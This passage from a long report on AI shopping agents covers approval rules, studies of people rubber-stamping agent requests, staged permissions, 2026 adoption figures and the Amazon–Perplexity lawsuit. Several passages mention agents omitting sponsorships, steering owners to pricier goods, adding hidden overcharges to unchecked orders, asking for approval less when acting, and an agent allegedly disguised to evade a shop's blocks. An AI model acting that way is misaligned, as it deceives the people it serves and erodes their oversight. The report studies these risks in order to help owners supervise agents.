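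The instruction to choose the cheapest option may have helped more than the table did. Without a table, a rule to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule cut the rate to 2.4%. An owner who cares more about taste or durability than price can't assume the same protection, and should tell the agent which column of the table to base its choice on. The table also has to include products the agent would otherwise leave out, so the owner should occasionally search for one or two independently to check for omissions.

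An owner can ask whether anyone pays for a recommendation, but a "no" is weak evidence because models often leave sponsorship out. Asking for the best argument for the runner-up is more useful. The answer may reveal a strength the agent never asked about, or a product it dismissed in half a sentence. Nobody has tested this as a defence, but it takes only one more question.

The owner can also test whether clues about income affect the agent's choice by sending the same request twice, once mentioning a student budget and once a surgeon's salary, without letting the agent buy anything. Some difference is reasonable, because a surgeon may prefer a more comfortable flight. But if the second recommendation costs twice as much and meets the request no better, the agent is responding to what the owner can afford. A new account gives a cleaner test, because an agent that knows the owner's past purchases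 already has a good idea of their income.

The household could add two sentences to its filter instruction: "Before choosing, make a table of every filter that meets the limits, using only facts you can check, and mark any whose seller pays you or the site where you found it. Below the table, write the best reason to buy the filter you ranked second." When the agent buys without approval, nobody will read the table that day, so the agent should save it with the order. The owner can then check it if the water tastes of chlorine again.

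## Deciding which purchases still need the owner's approval

An owner who studies a comparison table for every order may get better products but won't save much time by using an agent. Shahidi and colleagues describe delegation as a trade-off between the quality of a decision and the effort it takes. People shopping for a gas grill, to use the chapter's example, want the grill and don't generally enjoy watching an agent compile price lists. Some will use an agent because it chooses better than they do, and others will accept an equal or worse choice because it takes much less work.

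This trade favours using the agent more for some goods than for others. According to the chapter, most people find it easier to decide whom to sell a house to than which house to buy, because a seller cares mainly about price and speed, while a buyer cares about dozens of things. The chapter predicts that people will delegate more readily where their preferences are simple. Preferences about a water filter are simple, and those about a television are less so. The chapter also says that agents must learn when to act alone and when to defer to their owners, but it doesn't specify when they should do each.

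### A rule for asking

Approval prevents a loss only if the agent has made a mistake and the owner notices it before the money moves. It is therefore worth asking for when

chance of a wrong purchase × chance that the owner notices × loss > cost of looking

The table applies this to two purchases. All the figures are invented, and the owner's time is worth $20 an hour, or 33 cents a minute.

| | $24 pack of filters | $600 television |
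|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong purchase | 5% | 20% |
| Chance that the owner notices | 80% | 80% |
| Loss from a wrong purchase | $6 | $60 |
| Average saving from looking | $0.24 | $9.60 |
| Time needed to look | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| Cost of looking | $0.33 | $1.67 |

The agent should buy the filters without asking and get approval for the television. The decision about the filters is close, because reviewing the order would be worthwhile if it took the owner less than 43 seconds, or if the agent got more than about 7% of such orders wrong. The television clearly needs approval, since reviewing that order would be worthwhile even if it took almost half an hour.

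The losses are much smaller than the prices because the owner can return both products. If the shop refused returns, a wrong pack of filters would cost the full $24, and checking the order would save 96 cents on average, nearly three times what the check costs. An owner who only makes the agent ask above a set price will therefore approve some harmless orders and miss some risky ones.

The first order of each kind is also worth checking, because the agent may repeat a mistake in it. Suppose the agent picks a water filter that fits but barely removes chlorine, and the household would take a year to work out why the water tastes bad. Six bad orders over that year would cost $36, so checking the first one saves $1.44 on average.

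### What an interruption costs

A request for approval also interrupts the owner and delays the order. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, include both effects in a mathematical model of several agents that share one person's attention. Their main example is a manager whose agents each handle a different purchase. They trace the general idea to Horvitz, who argued in 1999 that software should weigh the benefits of interrupting someone against the drawbacks before doing so.

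In the model, each agent lacks one fact, which it can look for in old records or ask the human about. Every failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the fact. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the pitcher's model number appears in the household's old orders, and that a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance, so after a few failures the agent should stop searching and ask. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because it can compare delivery dates while it waits and withdraw the question if the number turns up.

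Questions from different agents also delay each other. A question about soap, which an agent could have settled by checking last month's order, may hold up one about a birthday present that has to arrive by Friday. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that ranks each task separately can always put the questions in the best order. Their method considers the tasks in pairs. In simulations with three or four tasks, its average losses were 18% to 31% lower than those of common rules for when to ask.

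A household can get some of this benefit by having its agent save non-urgent questions and send them together once a week. But the model is based on the assumption that the human's answers are always correct, and an owner with twelve orders to approve at once may not read the last few.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule uses averages, so it is a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose the agent sends $2,000 to a fake shop in one filter order out of 10,000. That risk raises the average saving from looking by 16 cents, to 40 cents, which reverses the decision about the filters. No owner could measure such a risk, because a household that orders filters six times a year would wait about 1,700 years, on average, for it to happen. A spending cap protects better than approval here because it doesn't depend on the owner's attention.

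Checking orders one at a time is a poor way to catch small errors that always favour the seller. An agent that overpays by $1 on each of 300 orders a year costs its owner $300. If the owner has a 5% chance of noticing the error on any one order, checking it saves 5 cents on average, so under the rule the owner should never check. The chance of noticing may well be that low, since participants in Anthropic's Project Deal barely noticed when a weaker agent got them worse prices. A provider that earns commissions could also learn which orders the owner skips and add the extra dollar to those. To find this kind of loss, the owner has to compare many past orders with prices elsewhere.

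The rule also treats looking as a drawback, though some people enjoy it. In slides for a 2025 workshop, Shahidi and colleagues mention Kurt Vonnegut's essay on buying envelopes as a counterexample to their own theory, because Vonnegut valued the errand itself. Someone who likes choosing coffee should go on choosing it, even if the calculation favors leaving the choice to the agent.

Some people want to choose what to buy themselves. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), participants supervised an agent as it used websites, including shops. They were glad to have it fill in forms and find settings, but many wanted to keep control of choices involving money or taste. One asked for the top three options, and another said the agent "should pause where I need to choose my objects".

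Shimizu and colleagues found similar reluctance when they asked fifteen people how far an agent could go in hypothetical cases. In the most favourable case, the product suited the buyer, the information was complete, the price was normal and returns were possible. Even then, participants withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 answers, and in most of those 37 they wanted the agent to confirm first. Across all the cases, they allowed automatic purchases in 50% of answers about hotel rooms and 25% of answers about clothes. Hotel rooms usually cost more than clothes, so people evidently don't decide by the size of the possible loss alone.

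### Approving without reading

The 80% chance of noticing a mistake is the least certain figure in both examples. The best recent evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which in manual mode asks permission before it runs a command or edits a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe.

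Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous permission request. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than someone spending their own money. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. Even so, shoppers could be three times as likely as the testers to refuse a bad request and still miss most mistakes.

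An owner with a 13.6% chance of noticing a problem would save an average of 4 cents by checking the filter order and $1.63 by checking the television order. Five minutes of the owner's time is worth slightly more than either. An owner who spends the full five minutes will notice problems more often than this assumes. Tapping "yes" in two seconds takes hardly any time, but it gives the owner a false sense of security. Approving a purchase on a screen such as ChatGPT Wallet's also leaves a record that the owner agreed to it.

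Psychologists observed this kind of inattention long before AI agents existed. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of people who review AI-written code, cites Mackworth's finding that people who watch for rare signals become worse at noticing them. It also cites the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people respond less to an alarm after repeated false ones. A request to approve a purchase that has nothing wrong with it, such as a bar of soap, is a similar false alarm.

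Reliable automation can make people less attentive too. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post, describes a 1999 flight-simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which an automated aid sometimes failed to warn of a problem. People with the aid missed 41% of those problems, compared with 3% for people without it. The post also cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which argued that operators of a system that usually runs itself lose the practice they need to take over. Similarly, an owner who hasn't bought soap for two years may no longer know what it should cost.

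### How approval changes with experience

In code review, people approve a larger share of an AI agent's changes as they review more of them. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. They approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* found that approval rose at a roughly constant rate, so a reviewer might never notice becoming less strict.

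Approving more of an agent's work over time can be reasonable if the work has improved. The coding agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. They lean towards habit as the explanation because reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less. But reviewers would also have less to comment on if they found fewer faults, so this doesn't rule out better code.

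Experienced users also skip approval altogether more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and in over 40% by their 750th session. Over the same period, they also interrupt it more, going from 5% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) to about 9%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they still pay attention but now step in when something goes wrong. People who dislike the tool probably stop using it well before 750 sessions, which would exaggerate the trend.

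A sleeping shopper can't interrupt an agent that buys filters at three in the morning. The nearest equivalent is to message the shopper after each order and give them a day to cancel it, as Amazon's Auto Buy does.

People also seem to pay more attention to a plan than to single steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections must be changes of mind rather than caught mistakes. Still, an owner may do better to review one monthly shopping plan than to approve thirty orders.

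Supervision can help people avoid manipulative web designs. Tang and colleagues tested 16 of these designs, such as boxes ticked in advance, and in 14 of the tasks people were less likely to fall for the trick when they supervised the agent. They often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they noticed fewer of the tricks than people who worked alone, because they looked mainly at whatever the agent had selected. One participant said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones." An approval screen that shows a single filter narrows the owner's attention in the same way.

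### Rules instead of requests

Owners who approve too readily could instead decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the person had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. Another set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

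The rules reduced the number of approval requests from 18 to about 11, but the group with rules let through about 60% of the unrequested actions, roughly 20 percentage points more than the group that was asked about every action. The likely reason is that participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them. They had themselves approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. The rules didn't reliably save time either, once Yan counted the time spent setting them. Since an "ask" rule still leaves the owner to approve each purchase it covers, owners should use "never" for anything clearly out of bounds and save "ask" for a few unusual cases.

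Owners can't rely on the agent to judge when to ask, either. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 48 situations in two forms, one where the model judged a proposed action and one where it carried out the task itself. Every model asked the user less often when it was doing the task, and for one the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. When three of the models had explicit written rules to apply, they made the right decision at least 97% of the time.

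Models follow some rules much better than others. In the tests by Shimizu and colleagues, models bought a product above the stated price limit in only 0.4% of cases. But with the most permissive instruction, they stopped before buying non-returnable clothes only 17% of the time. Giving each model a short list of one person's own conditions reduced unauthorized purchases for all sixteen models, though even the best model still made 11% of the purchases it should not have made. An owner who cares about returns should therefore make returnability a fixed condition that ordinary software checks before payment.

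A second model can check vaguer conditions. Shimizu and colleagues had a cheap model read the buyer's main concern and the product information, and require confirmation if the information didn't settle that concern. It stopped every purchase that lacked good evidence, and required confirmation about a quarter as often as a policy of confirming every purchase. The test cases were much tidier than real product pages, so it would probably miss some bad purchases in a real shop.

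### Widening permission in four stages

An owner can delegate little at first and more as the agent's record improves. The thresholds in the table are invented, so a household should adjust them to what it can afford to lose.

| Stage | Move on when | Move back when |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations only | Price, fit and return terms were correct in 20 recommendations, and the owner usually bought the first choice | The agent invents facts or hides a commission |
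| Approval of each purchase | Ten orders of the same kind contained no mistakes | The agent tries to pay without approval |
| Standing instruction for cheap, returnable goods | Over six months, returns were rare and prices stayed within 2% of those elsewhere | An order breaks a limit, or three orders in ten are wrong |
| Budget for a category, with sampled checks | This is the last stage | Checks find overpricing, or unrequested kinds of goods arrive |

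While the agent only recommends purchases, its mistakes do little harm, and the owner learns whether its facts are right. The owner's agreement with its first choice is stronger evidence that the agent chooses well if the owner has seen the alternatives without the agent's ranking.

During the approval stage, the owner also needs to check how carefully they review orders. A provider could occasionally show an order with an obvious mistake, such as a water filter that doesn't fit the owner's pitcher, and cancel it whatever the owner answers. An owner who approves several of these gets little protection from approval and should rely on limits and returns instead. Yu and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for code, in which someone else checks the work after a long run of approvals.

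Ten correct orders in a row are weak evidence that an agent is reliable, because an agent that gets one order in five wrong would still do this about 11% of the time. Checking each order is worthwhile once the error rate reaches 7%. To be fairly confident that the rate for filters is below that, the owner would need to see 42 correct orders in a row. But approving 42 orders costs $14 of the owner's time, and trusting an agent that gets 10% of them wrong costs only about 15 cents more per order than checking. A short trial is therefore enough for cheap goods that the owner can return.

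The owner should quickly go back to approving purchases when an order breaks a written limit, because one such order proves that nothing is enforcing the limit. A poor choice, such as a soap that smells wrong, is less serious. If the agent normally gets 5% of orders wrong, it would get three or more wrong out of ten by chance only about 1% of the time, so three mistakes in ten orders probably mean that something has changed.

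In the last stage, the agent might have $60 a month for household supplies and decide what to buy and when. If it places 120 orders a year, the owner could pick 12 at random and spend five minutes on each, comparing the price with other shops and reading the reasons the agent saved. That takes an hour, half the time needed to approve every order at a minute each. If the agent overpays on one order in five, the sample has a 93% chance of including at least one overpriced order. If it overpays on one in twenty, the chance is only 46%, so the owner should keep the results and combine them over several years. The owner also has reason to look more closely if the agent spends the full $60 every month, however little the household uses.

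Permission for one kind of product shouldn't carry over to another. When Shimizu and colleagues trained a program on one person's decisions about clothes or hotels, it did badly at predicting that person's decisions in the other category. The owner should also go back a stage when the provider changes the model or starts to take commissions, since the agent built its record before the change. A household that buys a television every eight years will never reach ten orders, so it should keep approving each one, which takes five minutes.

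## How much buying people have handed over so far

At the end of 2026, most people who shopped with AI used it for advice and bought the product themselves. News reports can give a different impression because companies measure "AI shopping" in different ways. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), published by Forter, a company that checks online orders for fraud, distinguishes three measures. AI-referred traffic is people who reach a shop by clicking a link in an AI assistant. AI-influenced sales are purchases in which AI played any part, such as suggesting a gift. Agent orders are those an agent completed itself, from finding the product to paying for it.

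Estimates vary widely. Before the holidays, the software company Salesforce projected that AI would drive 21% of worldwide spending in the week of Black Friday and Cyber Monday, or $75.8 billion of $357 billion. But agents acting on their own made less than 1% of the purchases, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). Both figures could be right, because a purchase someone makes in a shop after asking a chatbot for gift ideas may count towards the first but not the second.

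### From asking to buying

Most publishers of these figures have something to sell. *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (Adobe, 2026) draws on Adobe's own software for analysing website visitors. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) repeats a figure that Stripe gave to the New York Times. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) cites the National Retail Federation, the retailers' trade association. The poll that Wahba reports was probably one that Morning Consult ran for Visa in October 2026. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) gives the share of orders that agents placed.

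| Step | Result | Who or what it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 54% had used AI for at least one shopping task | Adults in a poll | Wahba, probably from Visa |
| Research | 59% planned to use AI that weekend | US shoppers | National Retail Federation |
| Click from an assistant to a shop | Under 1% of web traffic | Retailers' websites | The consultancy Bain, from Similarweb data |
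| Click from an assistant to a shop | Up 91% in a year | US retail sites on Cyber Monday | Adobe |
| Willingness to let AI pay | 23% trusted it with transactions | Adults in a poll | Wahba, probably from Visa |
| Agent places the order | $20 million | Stripe's payments, Black Friday to Cyber Monday | Stripe |
| Agent places the order | About 1 order in 6,150 | Black Friday orders | Manic |

None of these figures separates orders the owner approved from orders placed under a standing instruction, so the number of purchases that AI agents make without approval must be even smaller.

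Although 23% of adults would trust an AI agent to pay for them, hardly any of them used one to do so on Black Friday. Some had no agent that could pay, and others may have had nothing to buy that justified the effort of setting one up.

The share of web traffic, by contrast, understates AI's influence, because a person who reads a chatbot's advice on televisions and then types a shop's address into the browser is counted as an ordinary visitor. AI may therefore influence far more than 1% of purchases. But people don't always follow the advice. *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags* (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen, 2026) reports that most users check a recommendation before buying, especially for expensive or health-related products.

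The year before, Visa found that 47% of Americans were using AI for holiday shopping. The most common uses were finding gift ideas (21%) and researching products (16%), according to PYMNTS's *Visa*. The seven-point difference between the 47% and the 54% is weak evidence of growth, because the 54% also includes people who used AI only for shopping outside the holidays, such as someone who once asked a chatbot about a kettle in March.

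Nearly all of this evidence is American. Morning Consult interviewed adults in twelve countries, including the UK, France, Germany and Spain, for Visa's *AI and digital currencies drive consumer spending trends*. But it interviewed them in October 2025, almost a year before Meta released the agent that now places the most orders on Forter's network, so the answers are at best a baseline for Europe. European attitudes could well differ from American ones, since Europeans have a right to return most online purchases and so stand to lose less from an agent's mistake.

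### Black Friday and Cyber Monday

Traffic from AI assistants is still growing quickly, but less quickly than before. Adobe reports that it rose 91% in one year and 1,373% in two, which means it grew almost eightfold in the first year and almost doubled in the second.

People who arrived from an AI assistant on Cyber Monday were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors, compared with 17% a year earlier, and brought in about twice as much revenue per visit. If assistants supplied 1% of visits, the most Bain's figure allows, these visitors would account for about 2% of online sales that day, or some $300 million. These figures don't prove that assistants make people spend more. Someone who has already compared products in a chat is closer to buying on arrival, and people who use assistants may be richer or keener shoppers. In a survey for PYMNTS's *Black Friday’s Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead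 the Way* (2026), people who used AI for most of their Black Friday purchases expected to spend 46% more than average, but they had started with bigger budgets.

Agents' own orders were tiny by comparison. The $20 million that passed through Stripe was one dollar for every $2,000 the company processed over the same days in 2025. A founder of Evertune, which tracks how AI models describe brands, called the growth "definitely disappointing".

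Stripe's own announcement, summarized in FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026), makes spending through agents look much larger. It reached 115 times its September 1 level and a rate of over $1 billion a year. On Black Friday it was 95% higher than on the previous Friday, and 41% of the people who used agents over the weekend were doing so for the first time. These figures are compatible with the total of $20 million over four days. That total is $5 million a day, so a 115-fold rise implies that agents were spending only some tens of thousands of dollars a day at the start of September. Almost any successful product would grow very fast from such a low starting point. The yearly rate would also hold only if people kept shopping all year as they do in its busiest week.

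Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 holiday season. If agents placed one order in 6,150 this year, their share last year would have been roughly one in a million. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 when people bought directly, so agents' share of spending is about twice their share of orders, or one dollar in 2,800. That is reasonably close to Stripe's one in 2,000, given that the figures come from different companies.

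### From Instant Checkout to Muse

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT, and promised to add many more shops. The customer picked the product and confirmed the order, so ChatGPT took over little except the checkout. OpenAI abandoned the feature in March 2026 and sent customers back to the shops' own checkouts. Walmart, which had offered some products this way, said customers completed these purchases about a third as often as when they clicked through to its website.

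A shop's own checkout has some advantages. It already has the customer's address and card, applies loyalty points, and lets people add batteries when they buy a toy. Instant Checkout depended on shops to connect their systems to ChatGPT, and at first it handled only one item at a time. The protocol behind it survived. In the last week of November 2026, ChatGPT accounted for 18% of agent orders on Forter's network.

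Meta took a different approach with Muse, a personal agent it introduced in September 2026. Muse uses a shop's website as a person would, adding products to the cart, filling in the forms and paying, so the shop doesn't have to build anything. Forter first detected it in the week of September 21, when agent orders were up 229% on a month earlier. In the week of November 23–29, Muse placed 53% of agent orders on the network, and xAI's Grok, which works the same way, placed 19%. The share of agent orders that went through shops' ordinary pages rose from 15% in early September to 80% by late November.

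These are shares of orders at shops that use one fraud-prevention company, and they don't measure who sends the most traffic. A shop that successfully blocks agents contributes no orders. Still, within about two months, an agent that can use any website had overtaken those that need the shop's help.

Landymore reports that Muse is free to use and that Meta hopes to cover its cost with fees on the purchases it completes. Meta therefore earns nothing when Muse advises a user against buying something.

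### Why agents browse more than they buy

An agent can visit many pages for one purchase. Suppose it looks for a water filter in eight shops, opens five product pages in each and buys one filter. The shops get 40 page views and one order between them, and seven of them get a visitor who buys nothing. An agent that checks the price of some headphones every hour for a month makes 720 visits for at most one sale. No person would do this, because their time is worth more than the likely saving.

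Many owners also ask only for a comparison. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) describes a shopper whose agent finds a retailer she has never used, but who then buys somewhere else. The retailer's records show an agent that didn't buy, and the shop where she paid may have no sign that an agent was involved. An agent can also fail at the checkout because it makes a mistake or the shop's bot defences block it.

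The conversion rate for AI traffic can look excellent or terrible depending on which visits a company counts. Adobe counts people who click a link in an assistant, usually after they have compared products, while security companies such as DataDome count visits by the software, which is often still comparing them.

Websites funded by advertising have a worse problem with agents than shops do, because an agent's visit uses their servers but no person sees the adverts. In September 2026 Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI agents by default on pages with adverts, though it still admits search engines' crawlers. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* (2026) notes that this affects the tools people use to compare products. If the household's kitchen site used Cloudflare and kept the default setting, other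 people's shopping agents couldn't read its reviews or follow the links that earn it commissions.

### Which shops let agents in

Amazon blocks outside agents and offers its own assistant. According to Wahba, the consultancy Kearney credits that assistant with $12 billion in additional sales in 2025, or 2% of Amazon's business. Walmart has its own assistant, Sparky, but also lets Google's Gemini find and sell its products. Sparky's users spend 35% more per order than Walmart's average customer. Target lets people buy its products through ChatGPT. Its chief executive says such sales are small but wants the company to be at the forefront of any change in how people buy.

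Two shops might reasonably disagree about whether to block outside agents. Suppose a shop earns $2 on each order, plus $1 from advertisers if a person looks at the pages. A hundred orders from agents bring in $200. If the shop blocks the agents, it earns $300 if all hundred customers come in person, but only $150 if half of them do. Blocking earns more when over two thirds of the customers would come anyway. Amazon has good reason to think they would, given its enormous number of regular customers and its large advertising business. A shop that people visit less often has more to gain from agents that bring it customers.

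Refusing agents could lose Amazon more sales if agents become popular enough that owners stop visiting shops themselves. Amazon could then no longer expect an owner whose agent it refused to visit its site instead.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon has also gone to court to keep outside agents away. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop in the user's Amazon account. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the assistant as an ordinary visitor and told it to stop, then sued when it didn't. Perplexity argues that Amazon wants to suppress a rival product that undermines its advertising and its efforts to sell customers more, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

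On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems while the case went on. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered those systems without authorization after Amazon's warning and had sent private user data to its own servers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order during the appeal and cancelled it on August 4.

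The legal question is who "accesses" Amazon's computers when the assistant shops. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the browser on the user's own machine requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers.

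Perplexity compared this to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does much more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself had described the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. Without deciding which comparison was better, the judges held that the assistant is a tool, not a person, and that receiving screenshots and sending instructions isn't entry into Amazon's servers. They concluded that it is the user who accesses the servers. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason, even though that law may define access more broadly.

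Amazon had relied on an earlier case in which Facebook won against a company that kept entering its site after Facebook told it to stop. The judges thought that case didn't quite fit. Civil liberties groups had urged them to reject Amazon's reading of the law, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. The law also carries criminal penalties, so a broad reading could make it a crime to disobey a website's owner.

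Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*. The case then returned to the lower court. The appeals judges had decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on its two hacking claims, so their ruling isn't a final judgment.

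The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to admit any agent. Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service and try to detect and block agents. A court might rule differently on an agent that opens Amazon's pages from its provider's servers, because in that case the provider's computers do contact Amazon's. And if the owner is the one who accesses the shop, the owner may also be the one who breaks its rules, and could lose the account.

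### Distrust or a wish to choose

People may be slow to hand over purchases because they don't yet trust agents, in which case good experiences should change their minds. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, takes roughly this view. He told the New York Times that this is "a three-month-old technology" and that people who use it seem to come back. Alternatively, people may like choosing things and want to keep doing it. Bryan MacDonald of the marketing agency PB&J, who like Tedeschi has a business interest in his own view being right, told the same newspaper that agents can solve shopping, "but it's not really a problem to be solved".

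People's wish to choose what they buy doesn't explain the failure of Instant Checkout well, because its customers still chose every product themselves. They handed over only the chore of typing, yet most still preferred the shop's website. Some may have distrusted Instant Checkout, and some may have found the shop's familiar checkout just as easy.

The average agent order is more than twice the size of a direct one, and in early and mid-November travel made up over 40% of agents' spending on Stripe, according to FinWave Japan. This is hard to square with distrust of agents, since people who feared mistakes would presumably start with cheap things like soap. Flights are expensive and often hard to refund, but people may hand them over because comparing forty of them is tedious. In the study by Shimizu and colleagues, participants likewise allowed automatic purchases of hotel rooms twice as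 often as of clothes. The first people to use agents are unusual, however, and may be less nervous and travel more than others.

Distrust can also be justified. In Visa's test of 22 agents, 43% of the shopping trips failed, so practice alone won't persuade an owner who refuses to let an agent buy a television. The agents have to improve first. Some other people would delegate but can't, because their favourite shop blocks the agent. Either explanation is therefore compatible with the low totals of 2026.

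Better data could show whether people keep approving purchases because they distrust agents or because they want to choose. Stripe or Meta could follow for a year the people who first used an agent in November 2026, and report how often they still approve purchases of each kind of good. The report would have to include people who stopped using the agent, because those who remain after a year are bound to look trusting. Approvals should become rarer for both printer ink and shirts if distrust is the main obstacle, but disappear for ink and continue for shirts if people want to choose.

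An experiment would be more convincing. A card company could offer randomly selected customers a full refund, including postage, for anything their agent gets wrong. American Express could do this by extending its promised protection to customers in random order. A refund removes most of the reason to distrust an agent, but it gives people who enjoy browsing no reason to delegate. If customers with the guarantee delegated far more of their clothes shopping than those without it, distrust would explain much of the reluctance. If they delegated more of their ink purchases but no more of their clothes shopping, many people probably just enjoy choosing their own clothes.

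Both tests need a record of whether the owner approved each order. AP2's mandates would provide one if more shops used them. Amazon's subscribers do show that people don't always want to choose, since they picked a soap once and have been content to let it keep arriving.

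## What happens to an economy when people no longer make the purchases

Agents placed about one in 6,150 orders on Black Friday 2026, so nobody has yet seen an economy in which they place most orders. People who write about such an economy often confuse the prediction that agents will choose what people consume with the prediction that production will stop serving people's consumption at all. The first could come true without the second, because people would still use the soap that agents chose for them.

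### Following $100

Suppose the household's agent earns $100 in a month. It pays $30 for computing and spends the other $70 on coffee, soap and a filter. The $70 is still final demand, meaning spending on things to use rather than on inputs for producing something else, even though the owner made none of the purchases. The $30 pays for an input, and the computing company passes that money on to its staff, suppliers and shareholders, who make purchases of their own.

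The agent could also put everything back into the business.

| | Agent shops for its owner | Agent reinvests everything |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $100 | $100 |
| Computing for current work | $30 | $30 |
| Goods for the owner | $70 | $0 |
| Computing and advertising to expand | $0 | $70 |

Sales and spending are the same in both columns, but in the second the owner receives nothing now. The owner may have a bigger business instead if the expansion works, but it didn't for most of the agent-run businesses tested so far. An agent that reinvests for a year and then buys its owner a year's worth of coffee has only saved on the owner's behalf, so production stops serving the owner only if the agent never buys anything for them.

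Gross domestic product (GDP) can grow even when people consume no more than before, because it counts business investment, such as a new data centre, as well as household consumption.

In principle, people's purchases could steer even an economy with no human workers. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, compares buying to voting on what companies should produce. The paper's mathematics comes from the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich. Goods that people buy have market prices, while goods bought only by other producers, such as car engines, get "shadow prices" that reflect how much they contribute to what people buy. If every production process in use breaks even at these prices and no idle process would make a profit, no small change in production can increase the value of what people consume.

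An agent that shops well buys what its owner would have bought, so its purchases influence production as the owner's would have. An agent that misreads its owner buys the wrong thing, but still something a person will use. The bigger problem is that people need money to influence production this way, and in a fully automated economy it can't come from wages. Rich people also have more influence because they can spend more. McAllester sets fairness aside, but notes that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income.

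### Companies that sell only to each other

Scott Alexander's 2016 essay *Ascended Economy?* describes how production might stop serving people. It begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers support families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother drives her child to soccer practice in one of the cars. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, and each replacement raises profits. Later an automated investment fund owns the company, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. The economy builds mines, railways and factories and grows quickly, but no person benefits.

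In the essay's simplest version, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so they could keep trading and expanding even if nobody else wanted steel or robots.

A mine also needs land and electricity, though. Suppose the two companies swap steel for robots every month, have $200 in cash between them, and pay outsiders $10 a month for land and power. The swaps use no cash, but the $200 runs out after 20 months. Kantorovich's conditions lead to the same result. In the companies' combined accounts, the steel and robots cancel out, leaving a loss equal to the bill for land and power. At least one company must therefore lose money unless land and power have no other use.

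Agents that sell to agents need a paying customer somewhere. Alexander raises a historical version of this point as an objection to the essay's argument. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on, so every company should serve people at least indirectly. Nobody would want to pay for a loop of companies that serves no one, so such a loop could form only by accident. One of the essay's first commenters added that machines might replace managers and investors but not consumers, because even in an economy with few jobs, the owners of the first AI systems would be extremely rich and still want things.

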